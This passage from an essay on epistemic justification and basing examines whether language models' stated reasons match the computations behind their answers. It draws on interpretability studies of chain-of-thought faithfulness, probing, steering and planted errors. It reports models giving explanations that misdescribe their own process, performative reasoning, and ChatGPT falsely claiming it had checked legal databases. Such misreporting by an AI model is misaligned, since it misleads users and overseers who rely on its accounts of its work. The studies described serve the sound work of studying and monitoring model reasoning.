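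It is less clear whether such a procedure is *available*, as Goldman requires. His definition depends on what would happen if the thinker applied the operation, not on how likely she is to apply it, so the model that rarely tries seems to qualify. Volpe's requirement is harder to meet, because something that happens in 2% of attempts isn't reasonably easy. If the samples are independent and the true rate is 2%, the researcher needs 35 samples for a better than even chance of seeing the factorization, and 149 for a 95% chance. Drawing many samples makes success likely, but someone must then pick out the right one, and if the researcher does this, the ability is partly hers.

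The instruction to check for divisors changes the model's input but not its weights, and it doesn't reveal any divisors. Like a reminder to a juror to think about the fingerprints again, it only prompts the model to use a means it already had. If the user instead writes that 7 divides 1,001, she gives the model a new reason, so its success no longer shows what was justified for it beforehand. On Volpe's account, a model that never checks for divisors unless told to is a doubtful case, because its ability can't guide its answers without the instruction.

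Further training changes the weights, so a model doesn't yet have an ability that such training would create. Similarly, a person who could learn long division can't yet use it to find divisors. But training can also lead a model to use an ability it already has. If a few examples with 15 and 21 are enough for the model to factor 1,001, it could probably divide already, and the training worked much like an instruction. If it needs thousands of worked divisions, the training more likely taught it to divide.

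| When the model factors 1,001 | Turri: does it have a means now? | Goldman: is a reliable operation available? | Volpe: is it reasonably easy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| In 2 of 100 samples, succeeding whenever it tries | Yes | Yes, if a rarely used operation counts | No, on a single attempt |
| In 2 of 100 samples, trying every time | Only if it can recognize its correct attempts | Only if it can recognize its correct attempts | No, on a single attempt |
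| Only when told to check for divisors | Yes | Yes | Doubtful without the instruction |
| Only after training that teaches it to divide | No | No | No |

If we treat the model as having beliefs, each "yes" in Goldman's column means, by his definition, that the model has propositional justification for believing that 1,001 is not prime. A "yes" in Turri's column means only that the model meets a necessary condition for that justification, while a "no" means that it lacks the justification unless we idealize. Vahid's revised condition can give a different result for the model that needs training. If its weights already store the multiplication facts and the definition of a prime, it may have adequate reasons that it can't yet use, as Ron does.

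The model's usual "No" still isn't doxastically justified, even if the model could have found the factorization, because the digit rule produces it. The same answer can be justified in the 2 samples where the factorization properly produces it. Propositional justification could be enough to make the other 98 answers justified too only if justified belief needs no basis, a possibility that Silva raises.

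Idealization is harder to apply to models than to people. Turri would measure an impaired thinker by what is typical of its kind. With Ron, we at least know what a normal human adult can do, but it isn't clear what kind a model belongs to. If the kind is all language models, a model that can't divide might have justification because other models can. If the kind is only models with the same weights, every copy has the same disability, so there is no better standard. Whether the model that needs training has justification would then depend on which kind we choose, even though the model itself would be the same.

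## Explanations written after the answer

A model that answers "No" because of the digit rule can then write "because 1,001 = 7 × 11 × 13". The model wrote this equation after the "No", so the equation can't have caused the answer, and on a causal theory it can't be its basis.

The argument is sound if "the equation" means the written text, but it doesn't rule out that the reason stated in the text helped produce the answer. Suppose a reporter asks Miss Knowit, the day after the trial, why she voted to convict, and she cites the fingerprints. Her explanation couldn't have influenced her vote because she gave it afterward, but the fingerprints had already convinced her. The same could be true of the model if its activations represented the factorization before it wrote "No".

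The opposite mistake is to treat a later explanation as proof that the reason was there all along. Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, calls this error "deferred commitment" and illustrates it with a guessing game. A user tells a model to choose a number from 1 to 10 secretly and reply only "DONE", then later asks which number it chose. The model answers "7". Suppose the program always picks the most probable token until the final reply, where it picks at random. Every replay then puts the network in the same state before that reply, yet the model may name 7 in one replay and 3 in the next. The different answers can't come from different numbers chosen beforehand, so if the model explains why it chose 7 at the start, it is describing a choice it didn't make.

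With 1,001, something in the activations did lead to the "No", so an explanation has something to describe. But the pick is still random, so if "No" has a probability of 0.97, the program will pick something else in about 3 runs out of 100. A model that writes "Yes" may go on to defend it, but no reason it gives can explain why it wrote "Yes" instead of "No", because the network favored "No" and the "Yes" came from the random draw.

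### Four ways an explanation can relate to an answer

Suppose that a model writes "No" and then the factorization. The explanation could relate to the answer in four ways:

- *It describes an actual cause.* The network represented the divisors, and this led to the "No".
- *It only shares a cause with the answer.* The network recognized 1,001 as a familiar composite number. This recognition led to the "No" and then to the recall of the factorization, which played no part in the answer.
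- *It begins to support the answer.* The digit rule produced the "No", but the equation is now part of the input. When the user asks again, the model answers "No" because of the divisors.
- *It does nothing.* The digit rule produced the first "No" and produces every later one, whatever the model has written in between.

These can overlap. If the divisors led to the first "No", the written equation may also support later "No" answers. An explanation that describes an actual cause of the answer will usually also result from that cause, because the state that represents the divisors leads to both. It then matters whether the explanation describes the shared cause or something else.

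The table shows when each family of theories counts the factorization as a basis of the answer.

| Theories | It describes an actual cause | It only shares a cause | It begins to support the answer | It does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causal (McCain) | Yes, if the cause was direct and strong enough | No | For later answers only | No |
| Counterfactual or dispositional (Swain, Evans) | Yes, in ordinary cases | Only if the factorization was a ready backup | For later answers, and for the first if it was a ready backup | Only if it was a ready backup |
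| A meta-belief is enough (Tolliver) | If the model believes that it supports "No" | If the model believes that it supports "No" | If the model believes that it supports "No" | If the model believes that it supports "No" |
| A cause and a meta-belief (Audi, Ye) | Yes, if a belief about support helps explain the answer | No | For later answers, on the same condition | No |
| A cause or a meta-belief (Korcz) | Yes | Once the model endorses it for the right reasons | For later answers, and for the first once the model endorses it | Once the model endorses it for the right reasons |

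Every entry in Tolliver's row is the same because his theory doesn't depend on what the factorization caused. Experiments on the causes of answers therefore can't show whether an answer has a basis in his sense, but they matter a great deal for the accounts of McCain, Audi and Ye.

### How a model adds 36 and 59

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model from 2024, adds 36 and 59. They looked for *features*, patterns in the activations that respond to something specific such as a number ending in 6, and worked out which features activated which others. The network reached 95 by combining the results of two parallel routes. One estimated that the sum was near 92. The other used only the last digits, 6 and 9, to determine that the sum ends in 5, much as a person uses a memorized addition table.

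The researchers also intervened on the last-digit route. The same features help the model complete a journal citation whose year depends on adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. When the researchers replaced them with the features for 9 + 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998, as expected if the model was using them to add.

When asked how it got 95, the model wrote that it had added the ones to get 15, carried the 1 and then added the tens. That calculation is correct and gives a conclusive reason for the answer, but the researchers found that the model had used the same two parallel routes to get 95 in this conversation. They suggest that the model learned to add and to explain addition in different ways. Training adjusted the weights until they produced correct sums, by whatever method worked, while the explanations imitate those that people write.

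The model is closer to Wiley than to Miss Not, because its actual method was a good one. Wiley recognized the roadrunner from a blur but sincerely cited a clear view of the bird. The model's explanation is also partly right, since the network did use the fact that 6 and 9 add up to a number ending in 5. Only the carrying doesn't match anything the researchers traced. One explanation can therefore include both a step that describes an actual cause and a step that doesn't.

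Later studies of other models also found little sign of the schoolbook method. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) describes largely independent circuits for the units, tens and hundreds. Its experiments changed the result in one column so that it should carry into the next, then checked whether the next digit rose, as from 528 to 628. The paper concludes that separate mechanisms probably handle carrying. According to *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable* (2026), several studies of large models have found rules of thumb that work for certain ranges of numbers, and behavior that doesn't fit carrying from right to left. The paper also shows that a small network trained on multiplication does represent the carry if spaces separate the digits, so a network can learn to carry.

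In *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, Dalton (2026) used probes to read the carry from Olmo-3-7B-Instruct's activations at the end of the question, before the model had written anything. Dalton then tried to switch the carry from 0 to 1 or from 1 to 0, using 64 pairs of problems, and checked whether the answer changed as the schoolbook method predicts. One technique succeeded in 12.5% of cases with the finished model and in 1.6% with a version from earlier in its training, while another never succeeded.

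Dalton acknowledges that these edits may have missed the carry if the network spreads it over many places. But being able to read the carry is weak evidence that the network uses it. Whether two digits add up to more than 9 depends only on those digits, so a probe could compute the carry from digits that the network merely stores.

### The attribute a model names and the attribute that predicts its choice

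The addition study examined one explanation closely. *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (Freedman and Toni, 2026) compared thousands of choices with the reasons that models gave for them. In some problems, a model chose between two drugs, each rated low, medium or high on efficacy, safety, adherence and durability. Neither drug was better on all four. The model named its choice and then the attribute it said had mattered most, as in "A. Safety." Other problems concerned public policies and software. Freedman and Toni tested four models, each with and without reasoning before the answer.

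To find out what the choices depended on, they fitted a formula to each model's answers on 400 problems:

log-odds of choosing A = b₀ + b₁d₁ + b₂d₂ + b₃d₃ + b₄d₄

The log-odds are the logarithm of the ratio of the probability of choosing A to the probability of choosing B. Each *d* is the number of levels by which A beats B on one attribute, and each *b* is the weight of that attribute in the model's choices. The attribute with the largest product *b* × *d* in favor of the predicted choice counts as the driver of that choice. Suppose efficacy has a weight of 1.0 and safety a weight of 0.8. If A is one level better on efficacy and two levels better on safety, the products are 1.0 and 1.6, so safety is the driver.

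On 100 new problems, the formula predicted 80.4% of the choices, but in only 61.0% of cases did the model name the attribute that drove the choice. The difference means little by itself, because guessing one of two options is easier than guessing one of several attributes. The formula also gets a fifth of the choices wrong, so some of the mismatches may be errors in the formula. Many others occurred when the two strongest attributes were nearly tied. Models disagreed with the formula in 42.0% of those cases, but in only 11.0% of cases where one attribute was clearly ahead. They almost never named an irrelevant attribute such as the symmetry of the packaging.

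Freedman and Toni then took 314 mismatches and removed one attribute at a time from the question. Removing the driver changed the choice in 59.2% of cases, and removing the attribute the model had named changed it in 36.0%. The formula was therefore the better guide to what mattered most. But the named attribute often mattered too, so many of these explanations seem to describe an actual cause but overstate its importance.

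Freedman and Toni also asked the same models, in a fresh conversation, to score how decisive each attribute was, without making a choice. The highest-scoring attribute was the driver in 61.3% of cases, almost exactly the rate for explanations given after a choice. Having just made the choice seems not to have helped the models identify the driver. In their explanations, they may have named whatever would plausibly decide such a case, although the two methods could also have succeeded on different problems.

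*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) found that a model's explanations help other models predict its answers. In the study, 18 models answered questions, such as whether a patient has heart disease, and explained their answers. Other models then predicted how each model would answer a slightly different case, with and without seeing the explanation of its first answer. Seeing the explanation removed between 11.0% and 36.5% of the prediction errors. For comparison, an improvement from 80% to 85% correct would remove 25% of the errors.

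Explanations by a different model that had given the same answer worked nearly as well. For the GPT-5 family, a model's own explanations removed 35.9% of the errors and other models' explanations removed 31.7%. Across the families, the advantage of a model's own explanations was between 1.7 and 4.3 percentage points. So most of the benefit came from information that an outsider could supply by asking what would make the answer reasonable. The small remainder is evidence that models have some information about their own decisions. Mayne and colleagues varied the order, so not all of these explanations came after the answer.

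Between 5% and 15% of the explanations led every predictor to the wrong conclusion. GPT-5.2 had to decide whether a car should continue straight and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to continue, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the positions of the men and women were swapped, it chose to swerve. The principle would have supported continuing in both cases, so it can't fully explain the first choice.

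### Looking for a shared cause inside the network

The position paper *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) gives a general reason to distrust such explanations. A model produces them by the same process as its answers, without access to information about that process, so they are unlikely to come from introspection. Researchers can test whether a model lacks this access, at least in simple cases.

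Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, built on the earlier experiments that gave GPT-4o randomly generated preferences. They trained Qwen3-32B to choose on behalf of 100 characters, such as Gregor Samsa buying a washing machine, without stating the characters' preferences. In separate conversations, they asked the model how heavily it weighed each attribute. Early in training, its choices already correlated with the intended preferences at 0.82, but its reports correlated with its choices at only 0.25. Later in training, these correlations rose to 0.92 and 0.83, although they had not trained it to make these reports.

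They then made 32 pairs of models. The two models in each pair chose equally well, but only one reported accurately. For every model, they measured how much each of the newly trained weights contributed to choosing and to reporting, then calculated how similar the two patterns were, with 1 meaning identical and 0 meaning unrelated. The average similarity was 0.34 for the accurate reporters and 0.08 for the inaccurate ones. In both groups, the weights that mattered most for reporting were in layer 38. The accurate reporters also relied most on layer 38 for choosing, but the inaccurate ones relied most on layer 49, which may be too late for the information to reach the parts of the network that put it into words.

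This is good evidence that the accurate reports and the choices often had a shared cause, and that the reports described it. An inability to report may therefore depend on where a network stores information rather than on a general barrier between answering and explaining. The test can't yet settle individual cases, because the two groups overlapped. Like the GPT-4o experiments, it concerned standing preferences rather than the reason for a particular answer.

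Atkinson and colleagues point out that an accurate reporter with a low similarity might be a "correct confabulator", giving true reports through a process unconnected with its choices. It would resemble a man who correctly says that he declined an invitation out of jealousy, but believes this only because he read it in his horoscope. His belief about the cause is true but badly based.

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, set a higher standard for introspection, which requires a state to represent another internal state as such rather than merely vary with it. A program that prints "my activations were altered" when a number exceeds a threshold could be reliable without monitoring anything in this sense. They found that four models often mistook a suggestive prompt for tampering with their activations, which weakens the case that models in Lindsey's injection experiments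 recognized the tampering itself.

Their standard is reasonable for introspection, but an explanation that doesn't meet it can still describe an actual cause of the answer. If the state that represents the divisors leads to "No" and also reliably produces a true sentence about the divisors, the user learns why the model answered "No". Keeling requires a justified belief about one's reasons, which may take more than this.

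Training can also improve explanations directly. In *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*, Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka (2025) used a separate method to identify the word that had probably influenced each answer most, then trained models to give that word as their explanation. Faithfulness improved on all three of their classification tasks, and there were some signs of improvement in longer explanations and on new tasks. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) concludes that some failures may come from current training and questioning methods rather than a fundamental limit. That would fit the addition study, in which the model had learned to explain sums from people who carry digits.

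### Reasoning generated backwards from an answer

When a model explains an answer it has already written, the answer is part of its input and can shape the explanation. *Measuring and Mitigating Post-Hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation* (Peng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studies this influence in a setting where developers give a model a question and its answer, have it write reasoning that leads from one to the other, and use that reasoning to train other models. The trained models won't have the answer when they reason, so reasoning that implicitly depends on it is poor training data.

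Peng and colleagues measured this dependence in three ways. They counted how many of the answer's distinctive words appear in the reasoning, measured how much easier the answer is to predict given the reasoning, and compared the network's uncertainty about each next word with and without the answer in view. If four words are equally likely without the answer but only two are with it, the uncertainty falls from 2 bits to 1, so the answer supplies half the information needed to determine that word.

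When the model was told not to reveal the answer until the end, fewer of the answer's words appeared, but the choice of each next word depended more on the answer. Peng and colleagues compare this to people who try not to think of something and so have to keep it in mind. Having the model first write an outline of abstract steps, such as "calculate the ratio", reduced all three kinds of dependence.

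So reasoning can be built around an answer it never mentions, and readers can't always detect this from the text. But we can't infer what the answer depended on from the fact that the explanation depends on the answer. Miss Knowit's explanation also depends on her vote, since she would have said something else if she had voted to acquit, yet it is a true account of why she voted to convict.

### Experiments on human explanations

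People also give reasons that can't have produced their choices. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) recounts an experiment in which Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson had people compare four identical pairs of stockings. Participants preferred the far-right pair to the far-left pair by almost four to one. They explained their choices by citing differences between the stockings that didn't exist, and nobody mentioned position.

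In experiments on *choice blindness*, Petter Johansson and colleagues had people choose between photographs of faces, then secretly swapped the chosen photograph for the other one. People noticed 13% of the swaps at the time, and gave confident, detailed reasons for choices they had never made. Wu repeated the experiment with 50 people choosing the better of two AI responses, and they noticed 9% of 200 swaps.

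These results show that people can invent reasons without realizing it, but not that they always do. In Wu's experiment, some people who hadn't noticed a swap still gave reasons that fitted the response they had chosen. They seem to have drawn on their real choice even though they were looking at the wrong text.

Wu also falsely told 15 language models that they had preferred the other response. Nine accepted this at most 1.5% of the time, and the other six between 4.1% and 33.0%. The models that rarely accepted it may have relied on their earlier text, which was still in the input, rather than remembering why they had made their choice. When Wu had the models first choose without giving reasons, DeepSeek-R1's acceptance rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%.

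A made-up explanation may also have lasting effects. Wu reports that people who had received the wrong face tended to favor it in later choices. Perhaps the reasons they had invented now supported the preference, or perhaps believing that they had chosen that face was enough. The same ambiguity arises with models. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that a model tended to keep an earlier answer that it could see, but not if the researchers attributed that answer to another model. So when a model repeats its "No" about 1,001, it may be basing the answer on its first "No" rather than on the factorization. A researcher could test this by deleting only the equation, then only the first "No", and comparing how often the model changes its answer.

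### Kornblith and Nagel on reflection

Hilary Kornblith argues that when people ask themselves why they believe something, they often infer reasons they never had and mistake this inference for direct awareness. He concludes that reflection mostly confirms what they already believed and makes them more confident but not more reliable. In milder passages he calls reflection a mixed bag, in general no better or worse than other thinking.

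Nagel (2024), in *Reflection, confabulation, and reasoning*, tests this view on language models. In her first example, a lawyer used ChatGPT in 2023 to find precedents for a lawsuit against an airline, and it invented several. When he asked whether one of them was real, ChatGPT wrote that it had double-checked and that the case was in legal databases, which it could not access. Nagel explains that once a claim is in the conversation, a story that supports it can become a more probable continuation than a retraction.

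She still defends reflection in people. Stating one's reasons lets others find the mistakes, even if the reasons are partly invented, and groups that argue about a problem usually do better than people thinking alone. Sometimes the stated reasons are legitimate even if the person didn't use them this time. Someone who learned to solve a kind of problem in stages may now see the answer at once, and can properly cite the stages when challenged.

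That defense would work for an adult who sees immediately that 36 + 59 is 95 and then describes carrying the 1, if she gained the skill through years of carrying. Her old calculations would then be like Sally's forgotten newspaper article, and they would be a basis of her answer only if original causes count as bases. The defense is harder to make for Claude 3.5 Haiku, because nothing suggests that its two parallel routes developed from practice in carrying.

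In her own experiment, Nagel gave GPT-4 a new problem about ordering pizzas for a basketball tournament. It wrote out the steps, reached the correct answer of 39, and accurately described those steps when she asked how it had got there. When she made it answer in one short sentence, it wrote 61. She then asked it to explain the 61, and it calculated 41, wrote that something was wrong, and ended with 64. Nagel takes this to support Kornblith's claim that reflection is worst where people need it most.

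Nagel's evidence about models dates from 2020 to 2023, and the particular failures are out of date. Claude Opus 4.5, for example, can solve many competition problems without writing any steps. A model can still consult steps it has written, because they remain in its input. Nagel says that GPT-4's account of its answer, 39, is more than confabulation *if* writing the steps was crucial to getting that answer, and its failure without them suggests that it was. A newer model might have been able to reach 39 without writing any steps. If it wrote them anyway, its later account could match them perfectly and still not explain why it answered 39.

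## Reasoning written before the answer

When a model writes "1,001 = 7 × 11 × 13" before it answers "No", the equation could have caused the answer, but the network's processing of the question may already have determined it. Similarly, Miss Not could decide on the first day that Mansour looked guilty, then spend a week going through the evidence with the other jurors.

Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, ran early tests that later studies still build on. They gave a model with 175 billion weights eight sets of multiple-choice questions and had it write its reasoning, usually in three to six sentences. They cut the reasoning off after each sentence and asked for an answer. The reasoning changed the answer less than 10% of the time on three sets of elementary science questions, but more than 60% of the time on algebra problems. In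 another test, they put a mistake into one sentence and let the model write the rest. The tasks ranked in almost the same order by how often the answer changed.

Reasoning can influence a model's answers without improving them much. On logic questions from a Chinese civil service exam, it raised accuracy by only one percentage point, yet the answers depended on it more than they did in any other task except algebra. This is possible because an answer can be based on bad reasons.

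Lanham and colleagues also had a model reword the reasoning, and accuracy stayed about the same, so the benefit didn't depend on the exact wording. This rules out some deviant causal chains, but a network that answers "No" whenever the reasoning contains multiplication signs would also pass the test if the rewording kept the signs.

The model's ability also mattered. On seven of the eight tasks, a model with 13 billion weights changed its answer after reasoning more often than the one with 175 billion. On addition problems, models of a given size relied less on their reasoning when the sums were easier. A model needs the steps less when it can already answer the question without them. These models are long out of date, but later studies have found similar effects of difficulty.

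### Reading the answer before the reasoning

In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) looked for a model's answer in its activations before it had written any reasoning. They gave five models, each with 1.5 to 9 billion weights, four kinds of yes/no question. In one kind, the model had to judge whether a sentence contained an anachronism, such as a man speaking into his iPhone during the bombardment of Iwo Jima. Every prompt ended with "Let's think step by step:", and they recorded the activations at the colon.

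The probe uses a direction in the space of activations, which is the difference between the model's average activations for questions it went on to answer "yes" and those it went on to answer "no". The probe scores a new question by how closely the model's activations for that question point in this direction.

They measured each probe's success by its *AUC*, short for "area under the curve". This is the probability that the probe gives a higher score to a random question the model will answer "yes" than to a random question it will answer "no". A probe that guesses has an AUC of 0.5, and one that always ranks the "yes" question higher has an AUC of 1.

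The table gives the range across the five models. Its last two columns show how often the answer changed when the researchers deleted the reasoning or replaced it with reasoning for the opposite answer.

| Task | AUC of the probe | Answer changed after deletion | Answer changed after contrary reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anachronisms | 0.99–1.00 | 2–14% | 52–78% |
| Social acceptability | 0.99–1.00 | 0–2% | 10–38% |
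| Plausibility of sports sentences | 0.81–0.96 | 10–52% | 16–54% |
| Logical deduction | 0.69–0.88 | 0–20% | 18–40% |

The AUC was above 0.9 in 14 of the 20 combinations of model and task. It was lowest on logical deduction, where written reasoning also improved accuracy most. Cox and colleagues infer that models work out these answers while they write. That is plausible for the task as a whole, but the results for the largest model, Gemma 2 9B, don't fit it well. Reasoning raised its accuracy on logical deduction from 65.4% to 89.6%, the biggest gain of any model, yet its answers were also the easiest to predict in advance.

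A probe may be able to predict the network's answer from the activations at the colon before the network has settled on one, just as a lawyer who knows a judge well may predict a verdict before the judge has decided. The probe can use any information in those activations that correlates with the coming answer. For example, if they represent a modern phone and an old battle, the probe may combine the two before the network has done so.

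Even a settled answer may have a good basis. The network may have used the fact that iPhones didn't exist in 1945 to reach its answer before it wrote anything. A written sentence stating that fact would then describe a cause of the answer without having produced the answer, like Miss Knowit's explanation to the reporter. There is some evidence for this. When Cox and colleagues translated the probes' directions into words, they got some gibberish but also words such as "impossible" for anachronisms and "inappropriate" for social behavior, which look more like judgments about the question than a preference for "yes" or "no".

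### Steering a model toward the opposite answer

To test whether these directions influence answers, Cox and colleagues added them to the activations at every token after the prompt. This often flipped the answer. Steering in random directions of equal strength, as a control, also flipped answers in up to about half of cases, presumably because a badly disturbed network answers at random. Steering along the probe's direction was always more effective, and the difference was clearest in the two largest models.

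The written reasoning behind flipped answers went wrong in two ways that they had predicted:

- *Confabulation.* The model states something false that supports the new answer. Asked about a sentence in which Lionel Messi does something only a basketball player would do, a steered model wrote that Messi is a basketball player and called the sentence plausible.
- *Non-entailment.* The model states true premises and draws a conclusion that doesn't follow. One wrote that limes are the cheapest fruit, then answered that the statement "Limes is the cheapest" was implausible.

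In a random sample of 200 flipped answers, a model classified 47 as confabulations, 40 as cases of non-entailment and 108 as both, meaning they had a false premise and a conclusion that didn't follow. Much of the steering therefore seems to have damaged the reasoning instead of redirecting it.

In cases of non-entailment, the premises can't have justified the answer, and they probably didn't cause it either. Confabulation is harder to interpret. The steering may have led the model to write that Messi plays basketball, which may then have led to the answer. Or the steering may have produced the sentence and the answer separately, much as the subliminal messages caused Toshiro's belief even though he had a news report to cite. Cox and colleagues acknowledge that they also steered the answer tokens, which may have led the network directly to "yes". Stopping the steering just before the answer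 would help distinguish these possibilities.

A more basic problem for a causal theory of basing is that steering adds a cause, so it may create an influence that wasn't there before. McCain requires an actual cause, but steering shows at most that a state *can* make a difference, as the broken incendiary device could have started a fire. A better test would be to erase the direction at the colon, change nothing else, and check whether the model still gives its original answer.

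### Deleting the reasoning or contradicting it

For the last two columns of the table, Cox and colleagues took 50 correct responses from each model on each task. They either replaced the reasoning with "..." or had GPT-5 edit it to imply the opposite answer without stating it. Leaving the answer unstated matters because, if *The Last Word Often Wins* is right, a corruption has the most effect where the text states an answer, regardless of where the real calculation took place.

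The contrast is largest for anachronisms. Deleting the reasoning changed at most 14% of the answers, while contrary reasoning changed at least 52%. Cox and colleagues conclude that the models formed their answers beforehand but held them "defeasibly", meaning the answers were open to revision.

Evans's theory concerns what happens when a person loses a reason, so it makes sense of this contrast. Deletion is like losing a reason, and contrary reasoning is like gaining evidence against the belief. A juror who made up her mind on the first day may change it when she hears a solid alibi, but this doesn't show that her first verdict was based on what she heard later. If nothing masked the effect of the deletion, Evans's theory implies that most of these answers weren't based on the written reasoning.

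A causal theorist should be more cautious, because if an early state and the written reasoning both supported the answer, deleting the reasoning would leave the answer unchanged even though the reasoning had contributed to it, as in the invented example of Model A. The effect of contrary reasoning shows that the network processes the text and that the text can influence the answer. This makes it less likely, but still possible, that the original text had no effect.

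The probe and deletion results also conflict in one case. Qwen 2.5 3B kept all 50 of its logical deduction answers when Cox and colleagues deleted the reasoning, although the probe could barely read those answers at the colon (an AUC of 0.69). The network must have been able to compute them in the few tokens between the colon and the answer, so a weak probe result isn't good evidence that the answers depended on the written reasoning.

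### Recall questions and hard science questions

Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, studied two much larger models, DeepSeek-R1 with 671 billion weights and GPT-OSS with 120 billion. Both are *reasoning models*, trained to write long reasoning before answering. The researchers cut the reasoning off at many points and tried to predict the final answer in three ways. They applied a probe to the activations of all the tokens so far, forced the model to answer immediately, and had another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, read the text and identify which answer, if any, the reasoning had reached.

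On MMLU, exam questions that mostly require recall, the probe and the forced answers were accurate almost from the start, while the reader of the text caught up later. On GPQA-Diamond, graduate-level science questions, all three started low and improved gradually. Boppana and colleagues measured the difference between the rates at which the probe and the reader improved, where 0 means equal rates. For DeepSeek-R1, the difference was 0.417 on MMLU and 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond. For GPT-OSS, it was 0.435 and 0.227, so its text lagged behind its activations even on the hard questions.

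When asked what people meant by "New World Order", DeepSeek-R1 wrote that it needed to recall the term, and it considered all four options three times. The probe's confidence in one answer was over 90% throughout. Boppana and colleagues call such reasoning *performative*.

In their contrasting example, the model was asked what a line of Python 3 code prints. At first the probe's prediction was the answer that would be right in Python 2, and its confidence rose to 90%. At step 38, the model wrote about the difference between the two versions, and both the text and the probe's prediction switched to another answer. A researcher who had stopped at 90% would have thought the first answer was settled.

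Remarks that signaled reconsideration, backtracking or a sudden realization appeared in 2.0% of DeepSeek-R1's reasoning steps when the probe's confidence stayed high throughout, and in 4.5% otherwise. Such remarks therefore seem to reflect real uncertainty, although they did not consistently come before or after the change in the probe's output.

The gap between probe and reader measures what the text reveals, not what causes the answer. The forced answers are more relevant to basing because they show that the model could have answered without the remaining steps. But on a causal theory, the later steps could still help sustain the answer. Miss Knowit might be convinced by the fingerprints on the first day, and the eyewitness testimony might become a further basis for her belief on the second. Asking for her verdict after the first day wouldn't reveal that further basis.

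In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) made three reasoning models with 14 to 26 billion weights answer after every sentence of their reasoning. They kept only cases where reasoning had made the model much more confident. Confidence usually jumped at a single sentence, which they call the *commitment boundary*. Gemma 4 typically reached it after 13–23% of its reasoning and gpt-oss-20b after 43–68%, depending on the task. The choice of model affected where the boundary fell more than the difficulty of the questions did.

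Scalena and colleagues call the steps after the boundary "epiphenomenal", meaning that they have little or no effect on the answer. One of their tests suggests that this is too strong. On competition math problems, they changed half of the numbers that gpt-oss-20b had written after the boundary, and the answer changed in 28% of runs. Leaving those steps out would have changed none of the answers. Some of the altered numbers may have been statements of the answer, which the model then copied, but copying is still a way for text that a model doesn't need to influence its answer.

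Changing half of the numbers up to the boundary altered the answer in 73% of runs. The comparison isn't quite fair, because in this condition the researchers also removed everything after the boundary, so the model had no intact steps to help it recover.

### Planting an error in one step

In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu (2026) took problems that a model had solved correctly in at least three steps. They changed one step, deleted everything after it and made the model continue from there. In math problems, they might change a 2 to a 7 or a plus sign to a minus. In other problems, they might insert a sentence that confidently asserts a wrong answer or rules out the correct one.

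The table shows how often the model then gave a wrong answer. GSM8K contains grade-school word problems, and BIG-Bench Hard contains difficult reasoning tasks.

| Questions | Gemma 2 9B: accuracy without a planted error | Gemma 2 9B: error carried through | Llama 3.1 8B: error carried through | DeepSeek-R1-Distill 7B: error carried through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 86.5% | 3.9% | 12.4% | 5.1% |
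| MMLU | 74.8% | 22.3% | 62.8% | 2.7% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 57.9% | 40.9% | 65.5% | 16.8% |

For Gemma and Llama, errors in the reasoning carried through to the answer more often as questions got harder. The DeepSeek model, trained on the output of a reasoning model, followed far fewer errors and didn't show the same steady increase.

The three sets of questions differ in more than difficulty, since Jia and Mu had at first planted numerical errors only in GSM8K, so they tested the missing combinations on Gemma. Verbal errors in GSM8K carried through to the answer in 6.5% of cases, and numerical errors in hard multistep arithmetic did so in 64.5%. Within MMLU, where the format is constant, the rate ranged from 7.5% in high school psychology to 53.7% in global facts. Difficulty here means difficulty for the model, which may partly reflect how often a topic appeared in its training text.

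The exact rates are less certain than their order. When two people checked a random sample of Gemma's continuations, they found that errors had carried through in 24% of the BIG-Bench Hard cases, compared with 44% according to the automatic labels. Many answers that the program had scored as wrong were right. In the same sample, they found that errors had carried through in 15% of the MMLU cases and none of the GSM8K cases.

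When a researcher introduces an error into a reasoning step and the answer changes as a result, that is the kind of evidence McCain's theory requires. The numerical errors provide the most convincing evidence, because some of the verbal ones state a wrong answer that the model could copy.

Recovery from an error is weaker evidence that the original step did not contribute to the answer. A person adding a long column of figures uses each subtotal to get the next. If someone secretly alters one, she may notice and add the figures again as a backup, but her original answer was still based on the original subtotal. Jia and Mu left the question in the model's input, so the model could have recalculated too.

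A changed step may still support the same answer. If someone changed "1,001 = 7 × 11 × 13" to "1,001 = 7 × 11 × 12", the equation would be false but would still show 7 as a divisor. A model that answers "No" because of the divisors should keep its answer.

Recovering from a planted error can even be a sign of good reasoning. A model that follows every planted error does base its answers on the text, but like Turri's Mr. Lacy it uses its reasons badly, since it would follow a bad step as readily as a good one. If a model checked each step, it would rarely carry an error through, so by this measure alone it would look like a model whose answers don't depend on its written reasoning.

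Jia and Mu tried to separate these cases by distinguishing silent recoveries from explicit corrections such as "wait, the problem says 3, not 7". The distinction matters to doxastic theories because a model that explicitly corrects a step seems to be evaluating it, which is some evidence that it has a view about its reasons. But the labels were unstable. The share of recoveries labeled silent ranged from 4.0% to 89.2%, depending on the instructions given to the model that assigned the labels, and the human readers classified many supposed corrections as silent.

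### Why steering changed answers but not behavior

Jia and Mu also trained probes to predict from Gemma's activations whether it would follow a planted error, and the best probe was right 86.2% of the time. They then tried to change what the model did by steering along a probe's direction, but none of 726 silent recoveries changed. Steering along eight directions at once worked better, though even at the strongest setting it changed only 14 of 57 cases where the model had followed the error.

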